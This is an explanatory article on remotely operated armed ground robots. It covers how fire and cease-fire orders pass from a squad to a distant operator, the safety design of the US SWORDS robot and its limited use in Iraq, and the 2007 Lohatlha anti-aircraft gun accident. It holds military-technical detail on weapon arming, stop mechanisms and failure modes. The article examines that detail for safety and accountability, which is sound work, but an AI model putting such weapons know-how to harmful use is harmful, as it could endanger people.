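# Remotely operated combat robots and the order to fire and cease fire

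## The armed robot, its distant operator and the two orders

An armed ground robot is a land vehicle with no one aboard that carries a gun, a grenade launcher or explosives. Engineers also call it an unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV. A remote operator drives it or fires its weapon, and usually does both. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, traces the idea to the Schneider Crocodile, a remote-controlled vehicle of the French army in the First World War. Noone puts Ukraine's present fleet of ground robots at several thousand, many of which only carry supplies and wounded soldiers.

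Some armed ground robots do part of the driving or aiming themselves, but a person normally decides when they shoot. That person needs to be able to give two orders. A fire order is an instruction to start shooting at a named target or area. A cease-fire order is an instruction to a weapon or unit to stop shooting at once, and here does not mean a truce between governments.

### The parts of the machine

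The vehicle is the simplest part, with a chassis on wheels or tracks, a motor, and cameras for driving. Electric motors turn and tilt a gun mount on top. According to *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014), the US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station holds the gun steady on the move and carries a daytime camera, a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and aiming software. By 2014, the Army had put it on more than 20 kinds of vehicle, including tanks. An operator in a tank sits just below the gun, behind armour.

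The weapons on that mount are ordinary machine guns and a grenade launcher, designed for a soldier's hands. An empty vehicle has nobody aboard to clear a jam or lift out the ammunition belt, so engineers at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons laboratory in New Jersey, built prototypes of an externally powered gun that the operator can load and clear from a distance. Reloading takes about six seconds. Remote clearing also helps with stopping, because the operator can make the weapon unable to fire (soldiers call this safing) without walking up to it.

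A radio, or sometimes a cable or optical fibre, connects the robot to the operator control unit, the console from which the operator drives, aims and fires. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a National Research Council summary of a workshop on such consoles, describes designs ranging from a handheld computer to a 17-inch screen. The link carries small commands to the robot and much larger pictures back. Speakers at the workshop pointed out that a ground robot needs more detailed pictures than an aircraft does, because its surroundings are more changeable, and that the radios of the day could not carry all the detail. Links have improved since then. Noone reports that satellite terminals now give Ukrainian operators longer and steadier connections than conventional radio, which an enemy can easily jam.

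The video still reaches the operator late. Robert Testa, who led the technical work on remote weapons at Picatinny, told Lopez that his team wanted to keep the delay to 250 milliseconds at most, roughly the point at which people start to notice the sight on the screen lagging behind the joystick. The guns fired ten rounds a second, so even with a 250-millisecond delay, an operator who is firing sees the scene as it was two or three rounds earlier.

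### Who drives, who aims, who shoots

Under full remote control, which engineers call tele-operation, a person makes every decision about what the vehicle and its weapon do. The robot only carries out the operator's commands, so it has nothing to do if none arrive over the link.

Under limited autonomy, the machine does some tasks itself, such as steering or keeping its gun on a moving target, but a person still decides each use of the weapon. US policy uses the term semi-autonomous for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Automatic driving is the older of the two capabilities. Army researchers told the National Research Council workshop in 2004 that their experimental vehicles had covered 93 percent of the distance at one test site, and 96 percent at an urban test site, without an operator steering. But Noone found that robots with the latest machine vision still have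 trouble crossing the churned-up ground between the Ukrainian and Russian lines.

In the remaining arrangement, the machine selects its own targets and fires at them. Such machines are rare on the ground more because they are hard to trust than because they are hard to build. Testa said in 2014 that his engineers could "easily" make existing remote weapons aim and fire by themselves, but that the sensors and processors of the time would give little or no assurance about what the gun was shooting at. That judgement is twelve years old, and both sides in Ukraine now increasingly use aerial drones that need no operator. Still, his statement suggests that moving from limited autonomy to self-selected targets can take little engineering, perhaps a change of software on the same vehicle.

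The three arrangements also differ in how the operator stops the gun. An operator holding down a remote trigger can stop it by letting go, and this is still true with automatic aiming if the gun fires only while the trigger is held. A machine that picks its own targets has no trigger to release, so it continues without any input from the operator unless a cease-fire order interrupts it.

### The ordinary squad

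A squad is a small infantry unit, one of several that make up a platoon. Under the U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024), the current manual for small-unit leaders, a rifle squad has nine soldiers: a squad leader and two fire teams of four. Each team consists of a team leader, a rifleman, a grenadier and an automatic rifleman, who carries a light machine gun. One team can shoot to keep the enemy behind cover while the other moves. The platoon's heavier machine guns belong to a separate weapons squad, where each gun has a gunner and an assistant gunner.

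Soldiers in such a unit stay close together on purpose. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Rifle Squad* (1991), an older manual for a larger squad of 13, orders pass from the squad leader to a fire team leader and then to the automatic rifleman. The team leader normally stays close enough to the automatic rifleman to control the weapon's fire. In the Army's machine gun team, the assistant gunner is even closer to the gunner. The assistant supplies ammunition, reports where the rounds are landing, takes over if the gunner is hit, and watches for friendly soldiers beside the target or between it and the gun. A machine gun with a human crew therefore has a second person watching for reasons to cease fire.

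Before any target appears, leaders set what the U.S. Army calls a weapons control status, which limits when soldiers may shoot. Under "weapons hold" they shoot only if someone shoots at them or orders them to; under "weapons tight" they shoot only at targets they have positively identified as enemy; under "weapons free" they may shoot at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The fire order then states who is to shoot, at what, in which direction, how, and when to begin. Machine gunners repeat each element aloud as they hear it, report that they are ready, and open fire on the word "fire". If they miss an element, they ask for it again.

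Because battle is loud, leaders also give these orders with whistle blasts, flares and hand signals. For cease fire, the leader raises a hand in front of the forehead, palm outward, and brings it down sharply. Often the leader crawls over to the gunner instead. After "Cease fire" alone, the gunners stop shooting but stay ready to resume, whereas "Cease fire, end of mission" ends the shooting altogether.

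The rules let more people stop fire than order it. Leaders give fire orders, although standing procedures let gunners open fire by themselves on suitable targets in their own sector. Any soldier may call a cease-fire for any reason, which makes sense because anyone could be the first to see a problem. The leader who gave the fire order must still formally end it, even if someone else has already called a cease-fire.

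A human shooter with a gun in hand also has a stop time, which is the time from the decision to cease fire to the last shot. The trade site Police1 described a test in which a researcher named Jason told police officers to shoot as fast as they could and to stop when two spotlights came on. Sixty-nine percent fired at least one extra shot, and some fired two or three. Jason attributed the extra shots to an impulse already on its way from the brain to the trigger finger.

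### From the decision to the gun

An order to a robot passes through an order chain of four links. A person decides, a radio signal carries the order, the robot's electronics act on it, and the gun's mechanism responds. An invented example shows what each link involves.

A squad is attacking a farmhouse. A ground robot 150 metres to the squad's left is firing a machine gun at an upstairs window, and the robot's operator sits 10 km away. A civilian comes out of a barn and starts walking across the line of fire. The squad leader sees the civilian, but the operator does not because the gun camera is zoomed in on the window.

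The squad leader decides at once that the shooting must stop but cannot stop the robot directly. The leader has to tell the operator by voice radio, so the human link involves two people and a conversation. Errors of attention can occur in this link. Speakers at the National Research Council workshop warned that operators make mistakes when they concentrate on one task for too long (as an operator intent on a window might), when something vivid but irrelevant distracts them, and when they manage more than one robot.

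When the operator releases the trigger, the console signals the release to the robot. A radio wave covers 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from the equipment at either end and any relays in between. The signal may not arrive at all, because a hill, a wall or a jammer can cause a lost link, meaning that the connection has failed or become too poor to use. Many remote systems detect this with a heartbeat message, which is sent at regular intervals. If the messages stop arriving, the robot treats the link as lost.

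When the cease-fire message arrives, the robot's electronics must cut the firing signal to the gun. They also need a rule for what to do if no message arrives. The gun itself must then stop. An ordinary machine gun uses the energy of each shot to load the next one, and it stops when a catch holds back the moving parts. If the catch fails, the gun can keep firing after the trigger is released, a fault known as a runaway gun, and a cease-fire message will not stop it.

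The rough figures here, also invented, assume that every link works and that the gun fires ten rounds a second without a pause.

| Step | Time | Rounds fired meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squad leader grasps the danger and decides | 1 second | 10 |
| Squad leader calls the operator on the radio | 1.5 seconds | 15 |
| Operator understands and releases the trigger | 1 second | 10 |
| Radio, electronics and gun | 0.25 seconds | 2 or 3 |

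Strictly, the stop time begins when the squad leader decides, so it is 2.75 seconds here. A careful operator would fire less than the table allows, because the U.S. Army normally has its medium machine guns fire bursts of six to nine rounds, and each burst would last under a second at this rate. People still account for nearly all of the delay when the machine works, but a malfunction can add a delay of any length.

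A gunner lying next to the squad leader would also need time to hear the order and react. The distance mostly removes the other chances of stopping. A gunner on the spot, or the assistant, might have seen the civilian without being told, and any soldier nearby could have shouted or grabbed an arm. Every soldier has the right to call a cease-fire, but with the operator 10 km away, only soldiers who have a radio on the right channel or are in view of a camera can use it.

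### What each failure costs

Fire orders and cease-fire orders travel along the same chain, and the same faults can stop either. If a fire order fails, the squad loses an opportunity, but if a cease-fire order fails, the gun may kill people whom no one now means to shoot. It therefore seems that the robot should be built to stop firing whenever anything is in doubt. Testa gave Lopez much the same principle for a lost link, saying that the system stops what it is doing and does not start anything new.

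Soldiers can also die if the robot stops firing, for example when a squad is halfway across open ground and relying on the robot to keep the enemy down. Testa himself noted that a soldier shooting to save his own life and his comrades' cannot tolerate so many dropped messages that "the weapon often stops shooting". Leaders of human squads face a similar choice when they decide whether weapons should be loaded, and the U.S. Army tells them to weigh the risk of an accidental shot against the need to act immediately.

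How bad the conflict is depends on how messages are lost. Suppose the console sends ten messages a second, the radio loses one in a hundred at random, and the gun stops whenever a single message fails to arrive. The gun will then cut out about every ten seconds, which no soldier would accept. If the gun instead waits for three missing messages in a row, random losses will stop it about once in 28 hours of continuous fire. On these assumptions, the designer can avoid nearly all false stops by letting the gun fire for an extra fifth of a second, or two rounds, when the link really fails.

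In practice, though, messages tend to be lost in clusters, as when the robot rolls behind a wall and receives nothing for four seconds, or an enemy turns on a jammer. No rule about counting messages solves this. If the gun stops after a third of a second without a signal, the enemy has a way to silence it. Waiting five seconds could let it fire another 50 rounds with nobody able to call it off. Somebody has to set the delay in advance, without knowing whether the squad or a civilian will be in the open when the signal is next lost.

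Any army that puts an armed robot beside its infantry therefore has to know how the robot changes the squad and what makes the robot stop firing when told to.

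## SWORDS: a US robot built to fire and stop on command, and its deployment to Iraq

In April 2007, engineers at Foster-Miller, a robotics company in Massachusetts, applied for a patent on a way to keep an armed ground robot under control. The company's first three armed robots reached Iraq that summer, and the US patent office granted the patent, number 7,974,736, in 2011. In *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method*, Morin, Deguire and colleagues (2011) explain that when they applied, the military had not yet fielded such a machine, mainly because of safety concerns. They want a gun that fires only when the operator intends it to, stops when the operator wants it to, and cannot be set off by a fault in the robot, the weapon or the electronics.

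SWORDS stands for Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System. Foster-Miller built the robot by adding a powered mount and an M249 light machine gun to the Talon, a small tracked robot that soldiers already used against roadside bombs. The conversion took six months and about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The operator carried a 30-pound console with two joysticks, found the target on its video screen and pressed a switch to shoot. The operator did all the driving and aiming by remote control.

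The robots sent to Iraq may not have matched the patent in every detail, but there is some evidence that they came close. Charlie Dean of Foster-Miller and Michael Zecca of Picatinny Arsenal briefed an industry meeting on the robot a year before it deployed. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) lists the safety changes that the Army had asked for. These include a fixed order of steps for arming and firing, a warning to the operator when communications degrade, and a kill switch that works from further away than the robot's normal fighting range. The Army also had the company disable firing on the move, because the mount could not hold the gun steady while the tracks were running. The arming sequence and the kill switch also appear in the patent. The patent adds an automatic response to a failing link, but the briefing mentions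 only the warning.

### From the key to the first shot

To fire, the operator first needs a key, which fits a switch on the console called arm 1. The operator uses a nearby selector to choose single shots or automatic fire. When the operator turns the key a quarter turn to the right, the console sends a message to the robot, where a motor-driven fork pushes the gun's safety button to "off". The message also enables the fire circuit, which works the trigger. The fire circuit returns an acknowledgement, the robot relays it by radio, and a light comes on beside the switch.

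Arm 2 is a toggle switch under a cover. The operator lifts the cover and works the toggle until a second light comes on. This light shows that the robot has connected power to the fire circuit and reported back. Another light stays on while the gun's safety is off.

The fire switch has its own cover and has no effect until both arming steps are complete. In single mode, a brief push upward fires one round. In automatic mode, it fires a 2.2-second burst, and the operator works the switch again for another. If the operator takes any of these steps out of order, the system gives an error signal and the fire circuit stays off.

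The acknowledgements serve roughly the same purpose as machine gunners repeating each element of a fire order aloud. An operator 400 metres away cannot feel whether the safety button has moved. The light changes only after the robot replies, so it shows that the message arrived and not just how the operator set the switch, but it may not show that the button moved. In the detailed description, the fork's electronics send their acknowledgement when they receive the instruction, and the console then displays the instruction as complete. Morin and colleagues describe no sensor on the safety button itself, so a jammed fork might go unnoticed.

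The sequence protects best against a bumped switch or a stray signal while the robot is idle, and less well once the operator expects trouble. Turning a key, lifting two covers and waiting for two lights takes several seconds, so a soldier watching a gate at night may well prefer to leave both arming switches on. The covered fire switch is then the only remaining safeguard. The patent describes no timer that would disarm the gun after a while.

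### The ways to stop it

The operator can stop the gun by switching off either arm signal, which disarms the fire circuit. Switching off arm 1 also makes the fork push the safety back on. The console has a stop switch that makes the weapon safe in a single action, and turning the console off does the same. All of these orders travel over the same radio as the driving commands, and the robot's main controller has to act on them.

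The heartbeat message lets the robot make its gun safe when no order can get through. If the robot's controller stops receiving the message from the console, it moves the fork to "safe" and opens a switch that feeds the fire circuit. The gun stays safe after contact returns, until the operator resets arm 1. A robot that loses contact behind a wall therefore cannot resume shooting on an old command when it comes back out, but a squad relying on its fire would have to wait for the operator to rearm it.

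Morin and colleagues do not state the interval between heartbeats or how many missed ones the controller tolerates. They count incomplete or interrupted signals, as well as total silence, as degradation. Under a strict reading of this definition, the gun would cut out often, so a working robot must have had some threshold.

The last way to stop the robot is a kill switch on a separate handheld module. The module has its own radio and power source and uses a different communication protocol. It also works at a longer range than the console, which can control the robot from up to 800 metres away in a clear line of sight. The kill switch signals a power unit on the robot that is electrically independent of the robot's other systems. That unit opens a relay between the battery and the robot's circuits, so the tracks stop and the fire circuit loses power.

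This second link also has a heartbeat signal. Pressing the kill switch cuts power to the handheld module's radio, so even a robot that missed the shut-down message should detect the loss of signal. During startup, with the battery connected, the robot's power unit turns on its radio for three seconds in every ten. It closes the relay only if it detects the handheld module with the kill switch unpressed, so the robot cannot run without the module.

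The separation matters because the stop switch depends on the robot's controller, which may be what has failed. If the software freezes while the fire circuit is live, it may not respond to another message, but the kill switch bypasses it. The longer range is useful because a robot with a faulty drive may be heading away from its operator. If an enemy jams both radios at once, both heartbeats stop and the design still makes the gun safe.

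Neither link helps if the operator does not know that the shooting should stop. In the patent, the operator holds both devices, so in the farmhouse example the squad leader who sees the civilian would still have to call someone on the radio. But the kill switch is a separate module with its own battery, and a unit could give it to the squad leader instead. The squad leader could then stop the gun directly, though doing so would shut down the whole robot each time. Morin and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

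In the patent's usual arrangement, the kill switch only cuts the power, so the fork and the gun's mechanical safety stay where they were. If the gun was armed, a soldier who walks up to the dead robot finds a loaded machine gun with its safety off, and nobody at the console can put the safety back on. The patent also allows for a version in which the kill switch moves the fork as well. The designers may have preferred the simpler version because the fork needs power to move. The robot would have to engage the safety before cutting the battery, which takes time and relies on more parts working when something has already failed.

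### Rounds fired after the decision

A momentary push of the SWORDS fire switch started a burst of fixed length, and letting go of the switch did not stop the gun the way letting go of a held trigger does. The Los Angeles Times gives the M249's rate of fire as 750 rounds a minute, or 12.5 a second, so a full burst of 2.2 seconds is 27 or 28 rounds. The U.S. Army's usual burst for a medium machine gun is six to nine rounds.

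An operator who changes their mind partway through has to do something else, such as pressing the stop switch. The number of rounds that leave the gun after the decision is then:

rounds = (operator's reaction + link delay + electronics + what remains of the burst) × rate of fire

The last term is the time left in the burst when the stop order takes effect, and it is zero if the order cuts the burst short. The patent gives the burst's length but none of the other times. Suppose the operator takes 0.5 seconds to reach and press the stop switch, the radio link adds 0.1 seconds, and the controller and fork take 0.2 seconds. The stop order then takes effect 0.8 seconds after the operator decides to stop.

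| When the operator decides to stop | If the order cuts the burst short | If the burst runs to its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the burst begins | 0.8 seconds, 10 rounds | 2.2 seconds, 27 or 28 rounds |
| 1 second into the burst | 0.8 seconds, 10 rounds | 1.2 seconds, 15 rounds |
| 1.8 seconds into the burst | 0.4 seconds, 5 rounds | 0.4 seconds, 5 rounds |

In the bottom row, the burst ends on its own before the order arrives, so the order only prevents the next burst. The assumed reaction is fast. One second is more realistic if the operator is watching the target and has to find the switch by touch. The middle row then becomes 15 rounds in both columns, because that burst also ends before the order arrives.

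Distance would add to these figures. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper on armed ground robots, put the delay through a communications satellite at about a quarter of a second in each direction. If the operator were in the United States, the order to stop would arrive a quarter of a second later, and the gun would fire about three more rounds. It would fire roughly another three while the picture that prompted the order travelled to the operator's screen. SWORDS used a local radio and avoided both delays.

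The patent leaves unclear whether a stop order can interrupt a burst, which determines which column of the table is right. Morin and colleagues list quick stopping among their aims and write that cancelling an arm signal disarms the fire circuit, so they presumably meant a stop order to end a burst at once, but they never say that it does. Disarming the circuit would not end the burst if the 2.2-second timer kept the trigger pulled anyway. Cutting the power would end it only if the device that pulls the trigger lets go when the current fails. A spring-loaded device would, but a motor that holds its position might not. Morin and colleagues also do not say whether the fork can push the safety across while the trigger is pulled. None of these measures is sure to stop a gun that keeps firing after the trigger is released.

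One advantage of the fixed burst is that if the link fails mid-burst, the gun fires at most the rest of that burst, even with a slow heartbeat, because no new fire command can reach the robot. With a held trigger and a robot that kept acting on the last command, the M249 could have fired its full load of about 350 rounds in 28 seconds.

### Three robots behind sandbags

The Army had meant to use SWORDS sooner and in larger numbers. The Los Angeles Times reported plans to send 18 to Iraq in the spring of 2005. In May 2006, Dean and Zecca expected combat units to start receiving them that summer. Three arrived in June 2007. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) reported that they went to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, officially as armed sentries.

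The 2006 briefing described more active uses. In one scenario, the robot would watch part of a base's perimeter from a forward position, making a round every few hours, while its operator sat several hundred metres back. In another, it would scout streets and alleys ahead of soldiers on foot. In a third, it would enter ground-floor rooms first during a search, with permission to kill anyone hostile inside. In each scenario, the machine gun goes ahead of the squad while its gunner stays behind and has to watch a screen as well as the surroundings.

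*Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a 2008 report by Magnuson, described all three robots in Iraq sitting in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, who ran the Talon business at Foster-Miller, told Magnuson that senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending the robots on combat missions. If the robot could not move, Quinn asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? A remotely fired gun on a tripod would have given the squad nearly everything that an immobile SWORDS did, without tracks and drive motors that could fail.

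Quinn also saw a circular problem, in that the Army had no settled tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with. Three were not enough. The Army authorised the purchase of 80, but its acquisition office did not seek the money. Almost a decade later, Magnuson returned to the subject in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* and found that nobody had ever built those robots.

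There were reasons for the sandbags besides safety. *Gun-toting robots*, a short item in the same trade magazine, *National Defense*, lists doubts that critics raised at the time. A child with a baseball bat could disable the robot, somebody could throw a blanket over it, or insurgents could load it into a truck and drive it away. A human machine gunner has comrades nearby who would prevent this. To guard a robot in a street the same way, soldiers would have to stay close to it, which would expose them to much of the danger it was supposed to spare them.

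SWORDS apparently never fired at anyone. Shay quotes a statement to Popular Mechanics in which Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the military's joint robotics office, wrote that the division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the machine gun in combat. So the deployment doesn't show how well the stopping system worked under fire.

### The gun that moved

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, spoke about SWORDS at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh. Magnuson reported him as saying that the turret had moved without a command, and that the gun had never fired by itself but "everybody lost confidence in it". Popular Mechanics quoted him as saying that the gun "started moving when it was not intended to move", and concluded that the Army had withdrawn the robots because they made people nervous.

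Other outlets embellished this account. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* described the robots swivelling round to aim at American soldiers. The article was partly a joke, but readers could easily have taken its central claim literally, and Fahey's quoted words don't support it. He did not say where the gun had pointed, or that the movement had happened in Iraq. Even an early Gizmodo post about a robot "rebellion" noted that Fahey had confirmed there were no inappropriate shots.

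Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reported that the company's spokesperson, Cynthia Black, counted three uncommanded movements in the robot's history. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company dealt with the first two by soldering joints twice and adding redundant circuits, but there was little anyone could do about the third. Fahey himself then wrote in an email that SWORDS was "still deployed".

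Engadget's *Army brings armed robots home from Iraq over control issues* relayed the company's claim that all three movements took place before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. That is hard to reconcile with Magnuson's later account, in which a robot moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the 2007 deployment. In that account, too, the chassis moved, not the turret. One of the three incidents may have been given a later date as the story was retold, or there may have been a fourth that the company did not count. Foster-Miller had an obvious interest in listing few incidents, but Fahey had no such interest, and he backed its main point, that the robots were still in Iraq.

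Popular Mechanics published a second article to correct the record. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* quotes the magazine calling the online rumour false but complaining that nobody had explained the "technical issues" in Gotvald's statement, or why SWORDS had lost its funding. Two years later, Shay also noted that the Army had never said publicly what went wrong. A few robots probably moved without orders during development or demonstrations. No source reports an unordered shot, and the story of robots aiming at American soldiers in Iraq rests on retellings such as The Register's.

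### Why confidence fell anyway

Gizmodo added its own defence to the company's account, arguing that SWORDS could not fire without a direct order and that only a long chain of malfunctions could make it both turn the wrong way and shoot. This is true when the gun is not already firing. The key, covers and acknowledgements make an unordered shot very unlikely, but they do not stop the gun from turning. If the mount moves by itself during a burst the operator has ordered, that single fault is enough to make the gun fire in the wrong direction.

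Dean and Zecca gave the mount's travel as 30 degrees to either side. If the robots in Iraq had the same mount, the gun alone could not have turned to face an operator behind it, contrary to what the headlines suggested. But a swing of 30 degrees moves the point of aim by nearly 60 metres at 100 metres, which is easily enough to reach the next group of soldiers. Suppose a broken joint drives the gun sideways at 20 degrees a second during a burst. In the 0.8 seconds between the operator's decision to stop and the order taking effect, the gun turns another 16 degrees and fires ten rounds across almost 30 metres of ground at that distance. The 0.8 seconds does not include the time the operator needs to notice the fault.

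Foster-Miller later patented a partial safeguard, *Weapon robot with situational awareness*, which uses satellite positioning on the robot and the console, along with sensors that track the turret, to work out whether the gun is pointing at the operator. If the gun points within a set angle of the operator, typically up to 10 degrees, the console can warn the operator or block the fire command. The robot can also keep its turret out of that arc. If the position data fail, the console can lock the weapon, but an override switch lets the operator fire anyway. The system protects only the person holding the console, because it does not track the positions of the rest of the squad.

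Testing could not have settled the matter either. Dean and Zecca reported that the Army's software safety tests had gone well and that its test centres had found no safety problems, although radio interference sometimes knocked out the video. For reliability, the Army required 300 hours, and two robots reached 527 and 584. Even if both had run for the combined 1,111 hours without one uncommanded movement, the result could have ruled out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only a fault that occurs more often than about once in 370 hours. Three robots on guard for eight hours a day would reach 370 hours between them in a little over two weeks.

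Fahey blamed the Army's haste in developing SWORDS. He said an urgent request from the field had led the Army to speed up the work, with less thorough engineering as a result. He also warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of the Army for 10 or 20 years. An official who believes that will keep a doubtful robot still even when the risk on any given day is small, because an accident could set back all armed robots as well as hurt people.

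Popular Mechanics thought this nervousness was inconsistent. In a passage that The Register reprinted, the magazine pointed out that the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, had killed 30 people in test flights and was still in service. The comparison has some force, but the Army had much less to lose by distrusting SWORDS. The robot did the work of a sentry with a machine gun, which the Army could get done in other ways.

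"Everybody" was probably an exaggeration too, since StrategyPage reported in October 2007 that the brigade's commander had asked for twenty more robots. He may have found them useful as they were, or wanted enough of them to start training properly. The doubts seem to have been strongest among the people who would have had to approve and pay for a larger fleet. QinetiQ, the British company that had bought Foster-Miller, later built a successor called MAARS.

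### The case against sending them at all

Lisa Shay, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, argued that stopping the SWORDS trial was right regardless of the technical facts. She wrote *Pandora's Box* as a student at the Naval War College, and the views in it are her own. She advised commanders not to use armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, even if a person made every decision to shoot.

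Her first argument concerns the law of armed conflict, which requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians. This was already hard in person, because insurgents wore no uniform and lived among civilians. A robot's operator had to do it with a camera that had lower resolution and a narrower field of view than the human eye, and perhaps a microphone. Concrete and steel weakened the radio signal so much that, Shay wrote, an operator in a city had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, and so also had to watch for personal danger while studying the screen.

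The same weakness affects the order to stop. Anything that makes it harder for the operator to recognise a civilian before firing also makes it harder to notice one who walks into view during a burst. The operator has to notice the civilian before using any of the patent's switches to stop firing.

Shay argued that the operator was not really safe. This was her answer to the objection that an operator behind a wall can wait and look again, whereas a soldier in the doorway has to shoot first or risk dying. That part of her argument is weaker now that satellite terminals let some Ukrainian operators work from much further away. The camera still limits what operators can see, even if cameras have improved.

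Her second argument draws on the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine, which called for precise force, respect for the dignity of civilians and close contact with the population. Driving an armed robot into a family's home serves all three poorly. It also suggests to onlookers that US forces would rather risk killing innocent people than expose a soldier to danger. Stopping reliably on command does little to prevent this damage, which begins when the robot enters the home.

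Shay's third argument is about the military profession. Soldiers have a right to inflict harm, she reasoned, because they accept the risk of suffering it in order to protect others, and a weapon whose only purpose is to spare the soldier removes that justification. As evidence about the people who would operate the robots, she cited an anonymous Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Only about 40 percent agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 40 percent of the marines and 55 percent of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a non-combatant. She thought it was too early to give such a force a weapon that distanced troops further from the effects of their shooting.

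This is the weakest of the three. Artillery and armour also let soldiers do harm at reduced risk, and few officers think them dishonourable. The survey covered troops with ordinary weapons, so it cannot show whether fighting from a console would make their conduct better or worse.

Shay answered the obvious objections. The US already used armed Predator drones, but she argued that a drone could reach targets where there were no ground troops, whereas a SWORDS operator was already close enough for soldiers to do the job. Robots were also noisier than soldiers and so less likely to surprise anyone. They would not save on personnel, since each needed its own operator and somebody had to repair it. She accepted that robots might save soldiers' lives, but said a commander must not protect soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk.

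Most of this depends on the kind of war. On a front line that most civilians have fled, there is no population to win over, so the argument from doctrine largely no longer applies. The operator still has a duty to discriminate, which there often means recognising, through the same camera, that an enemy soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

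## Lohatlha and the runaway gun: when the weapon itself does not stop

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape, turned away from its targets and fired along a line of neighbouring guns. It killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The gun, which the army called the Mark V, was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a Swiss design with two 35 mm barrels.

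The Lohatlha gun aimed automatically, but a crew of four soldiers operated it on the spot. Some headlines at the time still called it a robot cannon. An armed ground robot also carries an automatic gun on a motor-driven mount, and both parts can fail there as well.

### Eight guns in a line

Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave the fullest official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). He told parliament that eight guns stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way, to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. It was the battery's first day of the exercise with live ammunition.

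The gun has two modes. In electric mode, the barrels move and a computer keeps them inside boundaries that the crew sets in advance. In manual mode, the crew sights the gun on its target and clamps the barrels in place. All eight guns were in manual mode that morning.

The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. Lekota described this as a normal drill. When the gun's crew resumed firing, it swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, put the swing at 90 degrees. That would have lined the barrel up with the other seven guns, the furthest 140 metres away, which explains how a short burst could hit so many people.

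### How long the burst lasted

The first press reports described a much longer burst. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota later said the gun, whose magazines held 137 rounds each, fired 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". Reports that relied on him differ on the timing. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said one-eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht reports that he said eight shells in two seconds.

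Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, which gives a way to check these figures.

| Account | Rounds | Duration given | Duration at 550 rounds a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lekota | 15 to 20 | Under a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Mail & Guardian | 15 to 20 | One-eighth of a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Hosken and colleagues | Up to 500, from two barrels | None | 27 seconds |

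None of the minister's figures fits the gun's rate of fire. Fifteen to 20 rounds would take about two seconds and eight rounds just under one, so somebody may have mixed up the numbers in relaying them. The burst probably lasted between one and two seconds. Lekota had better information than reporters did on the first day, when their story also got the number of guns wrong. The length of the burst matters because an officer could do something useful in 27 seconds but could hardly have reached the gun in two.

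The accounts also do not establish why the burst ended after about two seconds. A full magazine would have kept one barrel firing for 15 seconds. Perhaps the crew had loaded fewer rounds, or the gun jammed again. A startled gunner might also have taken about two seconds to see the gun swinging and let go of the trigger.

### The broken pin and the software theory

Lekota announced the findings of the army's board of inquiry in January 2008. According to Semono (2008, *Lekota*), the board found that a connection had broken between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board wanted the guns redesigned for safer handling and tested again before the army accepted them back.

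The lever apparently switched the gun between hand and motor drive. If so, a broken pin could have left the gearbox connected to the motor even with the lever at "hand", and the crew would have trusted the lever. The lights on the SWORDS console had a similar weakness.

The broken pin is probably not the whole explanation, because several other guns had sheared pins and apparently did not turn towards the guns beside them. A broken pin could explain why the gun was free to turn, but not necessarily what turned it. The motor could have done so, or possibly the off-centre recoil of the one barrel that fired. The broken pin also does not explain why the clamp did not hold.

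Before the inquiry reported, there was much speculation about software. In an early report by ITWeb, a South African technology news site, an army spokesman assumed a mechanical problem, but Richard Young, an engineer, could not believe that the fault was purely mechanical. His company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery in the 1990s, and during firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers strung a rope between two steel poles to hold it, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that the Mark V was not designed for fully automatic control. His account is good evidence that guns of this kind could swing by themselves, but the trials took place about a decade earlier and are weak evidence about this particular gun.

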